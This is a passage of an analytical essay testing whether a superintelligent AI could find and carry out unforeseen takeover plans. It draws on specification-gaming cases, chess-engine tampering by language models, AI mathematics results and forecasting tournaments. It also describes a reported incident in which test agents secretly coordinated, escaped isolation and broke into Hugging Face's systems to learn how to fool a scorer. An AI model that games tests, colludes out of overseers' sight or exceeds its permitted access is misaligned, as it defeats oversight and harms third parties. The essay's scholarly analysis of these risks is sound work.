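The rules of chess haven't changed, but they no longer limit what can happen, because almost everything in the room affects other things. Yudkowsky therefore considers real-world tic-tac-toe a richer domain than Go as a pure set of rules. The Arbital article also proposes, as a working assumption, that any superintelligence able to do more than report what follows from the axioms of set theory has at least a one-in-three probability of being cognitively uncontainable. The article uses this figure to make the claim definite and doesn't derive it.

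The chess example shows that the official description of an activity leaves out most of what people could do. It is less convincing as evidence that some strategies are unforeseeable. Cheats have bribed, drugged and distracted opponents for centuries, and tournaments have referees and cameras because organisers expect such things. Only the radio would be likely to surprise them. Most of the tricks also require hands, money or helpers, and AlphaGo could only name a point on the board. Arbital also acknowledges that some connections between things are useless. Throwing a pebble slightly changes the Earth's pull on the moon, but an AI presumably couldn't use this to control anything.

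Defenders cannot rule out strategies that rely on mechanisms they have never heard of. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that less familiar rules leave more room for surprise. But, as with his example of the confined AI and its guard, the AI would first have to discover those mechanisms, usually by experiment.

### More options and fewer tests

Openness thus strengthens one claim in the transfer premise and weakens the other. It makes it more likely that there are good strategies nobody has listed, but it removes the quick, exact testing that let AlphaGo tell a good unusual move from a bad one. AlphaGo's evaluations were estimates, but the program could always compute exactly which position a move would lead to, and it had learned from millions of games whose results were certain.

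An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects interact. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would work, and an AI tests its plans in a simulation. If the simulation were perfect, every plan that passed would work. Suppose instead that it passes 99 per cent of the plans that would work and 1 per cent of those that would fail.

| Plans tested | Plans that would work | Working plans that pass | Failing plans that pass |
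|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | About 1 | About 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 99 | 9,999 |

If the AI tests a hundred times as many plans, it finds a hundred times as many that would work, but these are still only about 1 per cent of the plans that pass its tests. A Go program with tests this poor would play about a hundred bad unusual moves for every good one like move 37.

Further tests would help if their errors were independent. If the AI had a second, equally accurate test, about half of the plans that passed both would work, and a third such test would raise the figure to about 99 per cent. Rerunning the same simulation would not help, because a plan that benefits from a flaw in it would benefit each time. The AI would need information from outside the simulation, such as from a small real-world trial, which would take time and might alert people.

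Part of an open domain can sometimes be turned into a closed problem, like a game. The online game Foldit has done this for proteins since 2008 by scoring players on how stable and feasible their folded structures are, as Quanta Magazine describes. An AI can do something similar with software because it can run a copy of a program and see what happens, but it can't do this with a parliament.

Openness also makes planning harder for people. Generals and politicians have no exact simulations either, yet they sometimes surprise their opponents with plans that work. The objection therefore holds only if an AI would both do worse at politics than at Go and have a smaller advantage over people there.

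Researchers could measure this by taking a game that AI plays better than people and making it more open in stages, such as by hiding part of the position, changing the rules during play, adding players with partly shared interests, or limiting the number of practice games. The AI's advantage over human experts should grow as the game becomes more open if Yudkowsky is right, and shrink if the objection is right. The poker results suggest that hidden information alone doesn't remove the advantage. But poker still has a clear score and unlimited practice games, so the results don't show what would happen in a game that lacked those too.

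Another test would compare an AI's expectations with what happens. For each of many harmless real tasks, an AI could pick the best of a hundred plans and then the best of a million, and researchers could carry out both choices. If the choices from the larger sets succeed more often, the benefit of considering more plans outweighs the added errors. If those choices look better in the AI's simulation but do worse in reality, the AI is mostly finding plans that its model overrates. Plans unlike anything people had tried would be the most informative, since a model built from past experience is least reliable there. A record of such plans working at the first attempt would support the transfer premise far better than move 37 does.

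## Strategies that machines have found outside board games

Nobody seems to have compiled such a record, but programs have found many unexpected solutions outside board games. How far these support the transfer premise depends on how closely the conditions resembled those of Go. Four questions help to compare them:

- Had the designers listed the option? In Go they had, because every legal move was on the program's list.
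- Could experts recognise the solution as a good one once they saw it?
- Did the program have an automatic test of success, as AlphaGo had in the result of each practice game?
- Was anyone competent working against it?

A case is the strongest evidence against the closed-domain objection if nobody had listed the option and no automatic test guided the program towards it. It is better evidence about a takeover if someone capable was trying to stop the program.

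### Options that nobody meant to offer

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, researchers at the University of Sussex, wanted a computer to design an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which generates random designs, scores them, makes small random changes to the best ones and repeats the process over many generations. One successful circuit turned out to be a radio rather than an oscillator. It picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them into the kind of output that earned a high score.

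Bird and Layzell had chosen the components, but they had not considered that a circuit could use stray radio waves. A search that runs on physical equipment can therefore find options its designers never listed. Their experiment is a real precedent for Yudkowsky's imaginary chess program, which turns its own circuits into a radio. But Bird and Layzell's algorithm received a score for every circuit it tried, and its failures had no consequences. The radio also depended on the signals in that particular room, and engineers could work out what it was doing by examining it.

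Joel Lehman and colleagues collected many such stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In one, an algorithm meant to repair a faulty sorting program made the program return an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another, students' programs competed at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, and one program won by playing on very distant squares. Its moves were legal, as Move 37 was, but they won because its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent such a large board and crashed.

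In one of Lehman's stories, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test inputs, so they passed. He then made the test inputs resemble those of the main population, but the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, and some still passed. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. A competent person had failed twice against blind mutation, but he could study each failure and change the rules, and the organisms could not prevent this.

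Dharna and colleagues, who include Lehman, intended their 2026 collection as a sequel covering more of machine learning. Its 26 anecdotes cover the work of over 100 researchers, and 16 are new accounts by the scientists involved. One program designed quantum optics experiments that seemed impossible. Another, playing a video game, sought out hallucinogenic drugs in the game and used them to fake success. The collection also covers the poker program Libratus, which made "overbets", bets larger than the pot, at a time when top players did not use them.

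The collection concentrates on surprises that arose during other research, and mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a system will deceive or threaten people. This makes it better evidence that surprising behaviour arises without anyone looking for it. Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour commonplace in modern AI, but the collection cannot show how common it is, because researchers had no reason to submit the many cases in which a program did what they expected.

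They also argue that the same optimisation process produces both discoveries and exploited loopholes. Both usually begin with a score, and a program without one would have no loophole to exploit. The sorting program's test and the oscillator's score were poor descriptions of what people wanted, but the searches still used them to select which attempts to keep.

In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues trained simulated hiders and seekers against each other in a space with movable boxes and ramps. Each side faced skilled opponents and had options that no one had listed in advance. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps out of reach. After hundreds of millions of games, the seekers began climbing onto a box and riding it to the hiders' shelter, which the researchers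 had not expected. This worked because the simulation let seekers push themselves along while standing on a box. The hiders eventually responded by locking the boxes in place beforehand.

The researchers had written the simulation's physics without noticing that it allowed the seekers' strategy. As in Go, people can know the rules of a domain without knowing everything the rules permit. But the seekers needed more practice games than any real contest would allow, and they played them in an exact simulation.

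Language models sometimes find unintended ways to complete a task without practising it. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told several models to win against a strong chess engine. Nobody had suggested tampering with the game, but OpenAI's o1-preview tried it in 37 per cent of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 per cent. Tampering succeeded in 6 per cent of o1-preview's games. Some less capable models tried it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

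Cheating at chess is an old idea that the models had presumably learned from human writing, so the result is weak evidence that machines find strategies people could not foresee. It is better evidence against the claim that a program needs millions of practice games to find a way of winning that its designers did not intend. The models began each attempt afresh and relied on what they had learned elsewhere instead of practice. Still, they failed far more often than they succeeded, and the chess engine could defend only its position on the board.

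### From algorithms to Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies the evolutionary method to computer programs, but uses language models to propose changes instead of making them at random. An automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth.

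AlphaEvolve also produced a rule for assigning jobs to the machines in Google's data centres, which DeepMind says recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. The developers tested candidate rules on a simulator based on past workloads. A program can therefore find something useful in the real world even when the simulation is imperfect, unlike in Go. The simulator was good enough here because the goal was easy to measure, future workloads resembled past ones, and no opponent was working against the scheduler. Engineers could also read the rule before using it.

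Some early claims that language models had solved open problems turned out to be overstated. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, left more than 1,000 problems, many of which remain unsolved. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had solved ten of them. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), the model had reproduced solutions it found on the internet, which nobody had noticed or checked. Ten days later the company Harmonic reported that its model Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124 in about six hours, and a proof checker confirmed the result.

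Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that lists the problems, replied that problem 124 had two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out an important condition in two of the three papers in which he discussed the problem. Without that condition, the answer followed from a known theorem. In a milder version of what happened with the empty list, the proof was valid and the checker worked, but the statement was not quite the problem that mathematicians cared about.

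Bloom concluded at the time that AI had not yet solved a really hard or important open problem by itself, but that soon changed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts OpenAI's announcement in May 2026 that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

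Researchers dispute how much of the Navier–Stokes solution the machines discovered. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents on the problem after hearing that rival researchers were close to a solution. One of those rivals, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, said that OpenAI had followed the same route he and his collaborator had taken. Others accuse the company of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI denies. If Buckmaster is right, people had already found the promising approach and the agents completed it.

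In October OpenAI released a large set of further results. Understanding AI counts 706 significant ones. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, counts 722 manuscripts and reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. One result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward solving the most famous open problem in mathematics. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times for *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof used many ideas people had toyed with but never put together. In Boden's terms this would be combinational creativity.

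### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the points at which the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of exactly one-half. If this conjecture, known as the Riemann hypothesis, is true, mathematicians can estimate much more precisely how many prime numbers there are below a given size.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's language model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A small program called the kernel does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in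 another.

The next day the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four grounds for their confidence:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
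- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Comparing the two statements guards against the kind of mismatch that occurred with Erdős problem 124. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported some days later that nobody outside the team had yet made this comparison, but the communities' announcement describes it. The communities' certificate covers only the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also claims the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the statement to a wider family of functions and which Keating calls "vastly more important".

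Lean gives mathematics several features of Go. Its rules are exact, the goal is a fixed statement, and a wrong attempt wastes only computing time. The list of options is also complete, because every valid proof is a finite text that a computer could in principle reach by working through all texts in order of length. If each of the 17 million lines had offered only two choices, there would be 2^17,000,000 possible libraries, or about 10^5,100,000, compared with 10^360 possible games of Go. The real proof may be much longer than necessary, since Alpöge says the code "is full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to turn out to be superfluous. But as in Go, nobody could search so large a space without good judgement.

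Mathematics is only partly closed because the kernel checks whether a step is valid, not whether it leads anywhere useful. Somebody has to decide which intermediate results to aim for and which new concepts to define. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps. According to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), one was the length of a chain of transformations called theta lifts, in a part of mathematics that Alpöge admits he has not mastered. The proof is therefore evidence of joint discovery by a person and a machine.

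Few people expected a proof so soon, although nearly all mathematicians already believed that the hypothesis was true. Claude's earlier attempt had produced a different result about the zeta function, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product, and in August the company did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, had given a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

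The proof is a better example than move 37 of a solution experts cannot judge by looking at it. Go professionals could follow the likely continuations of move 37, but nobody can read 17 million lines of code. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, says mathematicians know the proof is correct without knowing what it is. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that no human yet fully understood it and that the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Keating's first impression is that it uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof, but James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to tell how much is conceptually new.

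It is also uncertain whether people could have found a proof without AI. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and had been sharing it with other mathematicians for months. They have not finished checking it. If the draft is correct, at least one person was able to solve, without AI, a problem that no one else had solved in 167 years.

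After Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. The proof is strong evidence of ability in long and difficult reasoning, but Understanding AI raises the possibility that this ability does not extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. Claude could have produced thousands of flawed arguments on the way to the proof, and the checker would have rejected them without consequence. Fields such as medicine have no such checker, and someone planning a takeover would not have one either.

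### The break-in at Hugging Face

Computer systems also give a program quick feedback, but other people own and defend them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents were language models that could work on long tasks by themselves and run commands on a computer. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives an independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for that investigation.

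The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to obtain a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. METR found that some of the agents' tasks were impossible, which the test's makers had not realised.

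Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another through a service OpenAI ran for installing software. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They also gained internet access, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

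The first explanation of the attack was that the models were looking for the test's answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass, and OpenAI still calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver of the incident. METR gives a different account of the attack itself. According to METR, the agents could already work out the flag for any task, but after reading the published ExploitGym paper, they acted on the assumption that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that most of the attack was an attempt to find out how the scorer worked so that the agents could fool it.

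These explanations are partly compatible, because some agents searched for solutions before the larger project took shape. METR's reading of the motive is well supported but not certain. It is based on about 1,300 transcripts that include the text the models wrote while reasoning, which is more direct evidence than the early reports had. But METR's investigators warn that they had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and that the data left out a small fraction of the communication.

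Whichever motive was stronger, the agents were wrong about the test. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted it days earlier, and the attack gained them nothing in the evaluation.

This failure is relevant to the closed-domain objection. The agents repeatedly succeeded at getting into computer systems, where an agent finds out within seconds whether an attempt has worked. They had no such feedback about the scorer, and they relied on a paper, built an elaborate plan on a false assumption and kept to it for days. They did try to gather evidence, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the others. METR says that this cooperation achieved things no agent could have managed alone, but the false assumption remained uncorrected.

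The strategy was mostly familiar. The agents used exposed login details and software flaws, as human intruders do, although some of the flaws were previously unknown. Programs had also cheated on their tests before, and OpenAI compares the incident with a decade-old experiment in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. The scale was new, with hundreds of agents that should have been isolated dividing up the work and sharing what they had learned. One agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the message board during its active periods.

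Even that was foreseeable, though OpenAI clearly did not foresee it. In late May, an internal team at the company saw an agent using an earlier message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs. In early July, its security staff rebuilt the service after an outage and erased the board without understanding its significance. The agents had a new one by 8 July.

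The agents faced competent but inconsistent opposition. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had not turned on its monitoring of the models' written reasoning for these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Some agents also got in each other's way, and some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical.

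### Which parts of the objection survive

| Case | Had the designers listed the option? | Could experts recognise it? | Automatic test? | Competent opposition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved radio | No | Yes, after examining it | Yes | No |
| Ofria's organisms | No | Yes | Yes, survival | Yes, and he eventually won |
| Riding on boxes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, an equally practised team |
| Tampering with chess | No | Yes | Yes | Only on the board |
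| AlphaEvolve | Yes, as any program the evaluator could score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Riemann proof | Yes, as any valid proof in Lean | So far only with proof checkers | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face | No | Yes | For each break-in, not for the plan as a whole | Yes, but patchy |

Machines can find surprising strategies that are not among the options people have listed for them. An algorithm much simpler than AlphaGo did so in 2002, when it found the radio. The language models weaken another part of the objection, that a program needs enormous numbers of practice games under the same rules. Neither the chess tampering nor the attack on Hugging Face followed practice of that kind, although OpenAI found that earlier training had rewarded similar cheating.

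The cases support the part about testing much better. Every success in the table had an automatic test, or at least immediate feedback on each step, and the agents at OpenAI went wrong where they had neither. Seven cases cannot prove that a test is necessary, especially since researchers mostly give AI problems whose answers they can check. A program might have found a good untested plan that nobody has tried or noticed. But the transfer premise would then depend on an expectation about such plans, without any examples to support it.

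None of the cases combines an unlisted option, a competent opponent, a solution that experts could not recognise and the absence of an automatic test. The Riemann proof comes closest to being a solution that experts could not recognise, but nobody was trying to prevent it. In the contests with real opponents, people understood the resulting strategies as soon as they saw them.

An AI trying to take control would probably do part of its work on computer systems, where the evidence for the transfer premise is strongest. It would also have to deal with governments, companies and the people who run them, and a plan that involves them can appear to be working for months before anyone learns whether it has. None of these cases resembles that part of the work much more closely than a game of Go does.

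## Long plans in an unpredictable world

The planning premise is that plans built from unforeseen moves would work reliably enough to bring about a takeover. Such plans would probably need many steps over months or years, and each step would depend on how people, companies and governments responded. Some writers who expect AI to surpass people at most technical work still doubt that it would be much better at this kind of planning.

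### The AI executive and the AI adviser

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman divide tasks by whether anyone can judge the result as soon as the work is done. Designing a bridge is a short-term task in their sense, because engineers can test the design's strength before anyone builds it. So is playing a game of chess. Devising a strategy to maximise a company's value over the next decade is a long-term task, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. By this definition, AlphaGo was doing a short-term task when it played move 37, even though the move's benefits came much later in the game.

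Barak and Edelman expect AI's advantage to lie mostly in short-term tasks, because extra skill helps less as the horizon gets longer. The further ahead anyone tries to predict, the more the outcome depends on things nobody can know. Eventually the best available method is a simple rule of thumb, which people can use as well as any machine.

Barak and Edelman also think that an AI with long-term goals would face people aided by powerful short-term AI, rather than the unaided humans that people picture. The short-term AI would do engineering and analysis and secure people's computers. For the takeover argument to work, AIs with long-term goals would therefore have to be far more useful than AIs limited to short-term tasks in several important fields, as well as being possible. Barak and Edelman doubt that they would be that much more useful.

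Barak and Edelman illustrate it with two ways of running a company. In one, people make the decisions and an AI advises them. The AI might suggest selling a product at a loss and explain that this would increase market share, a claim the managers could check. In the other, an AI is the chief executive and follows a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company sticks with it to the end. They compare this to a queen sacrifice in chess that is justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. The board would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work in a world much less predictable than chess, and they doubt that a sensible board would agree to one.

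Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people is Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors 0.6. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the average.

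This evidence is weak. Lawyers and judges, whose work Barak and Edelman count as shorter-term, scored 0.9, almost the same as the chief executives. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, suggests another explanation: companies may accept a somewhat lower score in return for other qualities, such as charisma. The scores also cover only the range of human ability, so they are little evidence about a machine far outside it.

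The line between short and long tasks is also unclear. A reader commenting on the essay points out that scientists pursue long programmes too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Another reader objects that an AI needs to find only one long strategy that beats people, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. They describe their conclusions as more likely true than false, and do not claim to have proved that no such strategy exists.

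### How far ahead anyone can see

The mathematical case for diminishing returns comes from chaos theory, the study of systems in which small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If the initial measurement is wrong by *e*, the error after *t* days is

*e* · 2^(*t*/2)

The forecast stops being useful when this error reaches some limit *E*, which happens after

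2 · log₂(*E*/*e*) days

If better instruments make *e* a thousand times smaller, the forecast lasts longer by 2 · log₂(1000), or about 20 days. Making *e* a million times smaller adds about 40 days. Forecasting a year further ahead would require measurements about 10^55 times more precise. Because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision, even an enormous advantage in data or instruments gives only a modest advantage in foresight.

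Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, ran a test of this kind on a very simple rule, in which each second's value is the previous value squared, minus 1.9. Measuring the starting value a million times more accurately extended the useful forecast from 49 seconds to 74. Real weather may be even harder to forecast. Guinn cites research concluding that local forecasts will never reach beyond 15 or 16 days, however much data forecasters collect.

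A system can be unpredictable even when its rules are known. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts shows this with an idealised pinball table in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. The ball bounces without friction between three discs of radius 2 centimetres, and simple geometry determines its path. But each bounce multiplies any error in the measurement of its position by about five. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 centimetres, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next disc. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring the starting position much more precisely than the width of an atom, so a superintelligence would face the same limit.

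This rules out one popular picture of a takeover, because the plan would require exact predictions at every step, and at some point chaos would make them impossible. In AI Impacts' version, an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. That sets off a chain of events, too complicated for people to follow, that ends with factories that can kill everyone.

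Chaos theory doesn't rule out prediction in general. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, note that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they cannot predict its exact state. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Seoul on a given day next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. In some systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but it is unclear whether this makes a whole person unpredictable. If it does, an AI would find it harder to manipulate someone precisely over a long period.

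### Twenty steps in a row

A long plan can also fail without any chaos, simply because it has many parts. Suppose a plan has 20 necessary steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. The AI would need a 96.6 per cent chance of success at each step to have an even chance overall, and 99.5 per cent at each step to have a 90 per cent chance overall.

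Barak and Edelman see a similar problem in training. If an AI learns only from the final result, and any step may lead to a dead end, the share of attempts it can learn from shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer. AlphaZero could return to an earlier position and try a different move, but an AI cannot replay a failed election campaign from the middle.

The obvious reply is that a competent planner wouldn't follow a fixed list. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that no AI could make a single plan for conquering the world that allowed for every possibility. But expert game players don't plan the whole game in advance either. They win by responding to the position better than their opponents do, and Sotala thinks an AI could adapt to new situations faster than people. Similarly, AI Impacts argues that people can influence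 the weather a little, for instance by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day as their old forecasts go out of date.

Replanning helps a lot if the AI can recover from failures. In the table, the AI can retry a failed step once, again with a 90 per cent chance of success, but some failures end the attempt immediately, for example by alerting people.

| Failures that allow another try | Chance of getting through each step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
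|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 12% |
| Half | 94.5% | 32% |
| All | 99% | 82% |

The number of steps matters much less than whether the AI can survive its mistakes. An AI that failed to win a contract could bid for another, but if investigators found it copying itself onto stolen computers, it might not get a second chance. It would also have to notice its mistakes, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face failed to do.

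Planners can also avoid depending on things they cannot predict. Heninger observes that skilled pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and sending it up a ramp that returns it to them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* expects a good AI planner to choose plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Money, computing power and influential friends would be useful to an AI in almost any future.

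But people could watch for an AI that collected such things, so making a plan more reliable in this way also makes it easier to foresee. A new weapon could be an exception, because it could be both reliable and unforeseen. Guns, for example, worked whatever the Aztecs did next. Once built, such a weapon would help a takeover far more than a long chain of clever manoeuvres would.

A third possibility is to make the world more predictable. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a reply to Heninger's work, gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its swings are normally chaotic, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. People similarly use contracts, laws and threats to make others' behaviour easier to predict. An AI would need some power before it could impose any of these, so this method seems better suited to keeping control than to gaining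 it.

The same reply argues that if chaos made long plans useless, people could not carry them out either, yet people build railways and win wars. An AI's advantage in long-term planning depends on whether people have already found most of the regularities that a planner could exploit, and nobody has shown that they have.

Chaos also limits both sides in a conflict, and a small advantage may be enough to win. Guinn, who thinks superintelligent machines might be only slightly better than people at prediction, acknowledges that a program that could predict share prices five seconds before its rivals could dominate trading. He also estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of their games. AI Impacts similarly concludes that Barak and Edelman's argument suggests the gap between a superintelligence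 and people with AI tools is smaller than one might expect, but doesn't show that it is close to zero.

### Whether people are already near the limit

How large the gap would be depends partly on how well people predict now. Sotala cites the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union, as evidence that there is room for improvement. The project graded probability forecasts by their squared error, using a version of the Brier score in which 0 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent earns 0.5. In the first year the best participants, the superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

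Sotala suggests that an AI could go further because people can keep only a few factors in mind at once. According to research he cites, human mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, while computer models can have thousands of variables. He also sees no reason why extra intelligence should stop helping right at the limits of the human brain, which depend on things like the size of the birth canal.

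Sotala's own sources also show the limits of skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent 15 years studying long-term political forecasts and found that experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, conclude that such forecasting is impossible. They ask how anyone could have foreseen the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. A takeover plan lasting many years would depend on forecasts of this kind, unless the AI could keep adjusting it.

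Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned the sceptical view into testable predictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no amount of skill can remove, and that people are already close to that limit. They name two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. In forecasting, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools. Both abilities would be valuable in a takeover that depended on human cooperation, and researchers have since tested both substantially.

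### AI in forecasting tournaments

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. Progress has been at least that fast. A July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had matched superforecasters on a regularly updated set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth.

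The entrants gave probabilities for events that would be settled by September, such as whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The best AI systems combine several companies' language models, which research different parts of a question and then debate the answer. Developers can also test a system on a past event by giving it only the information available beforehand, then adjust it based on how well it predicted the outcome. Human forecasters can't practise this way on events whose outcomes they already know.

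Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, calls these tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Betting results are even harder to interpret. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but journalists noticed him because his return was one of the best in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the cup, had made 6 per cent on $100,000 since June.

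None of this yet refutes Narayanan and Kapoor. AI should catch up with the best human forecasters and then improve very little if they are already near the limit, but it should overtake them by a large margin if there is plenty of room above them. The results so far fit both possibilities, and the next few years of tournaments should help to show which is right. *Tetlock Among the Machines* gives one reason to expect further progress, which is that some of the remaining faults look easy to fix. For example, the systems cannot open some web pages that people can read.

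The cup's questions were about what would happen, but a planner also needs to predict what would happen if it took each possible action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions of this kind, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article thought that AI was still worse at conditional questions than the top superforecasters. Such questions are presumably harder still when they concern an action that nobody has tried, as an unforeseen strategy would be.

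### AI against expert persuaders

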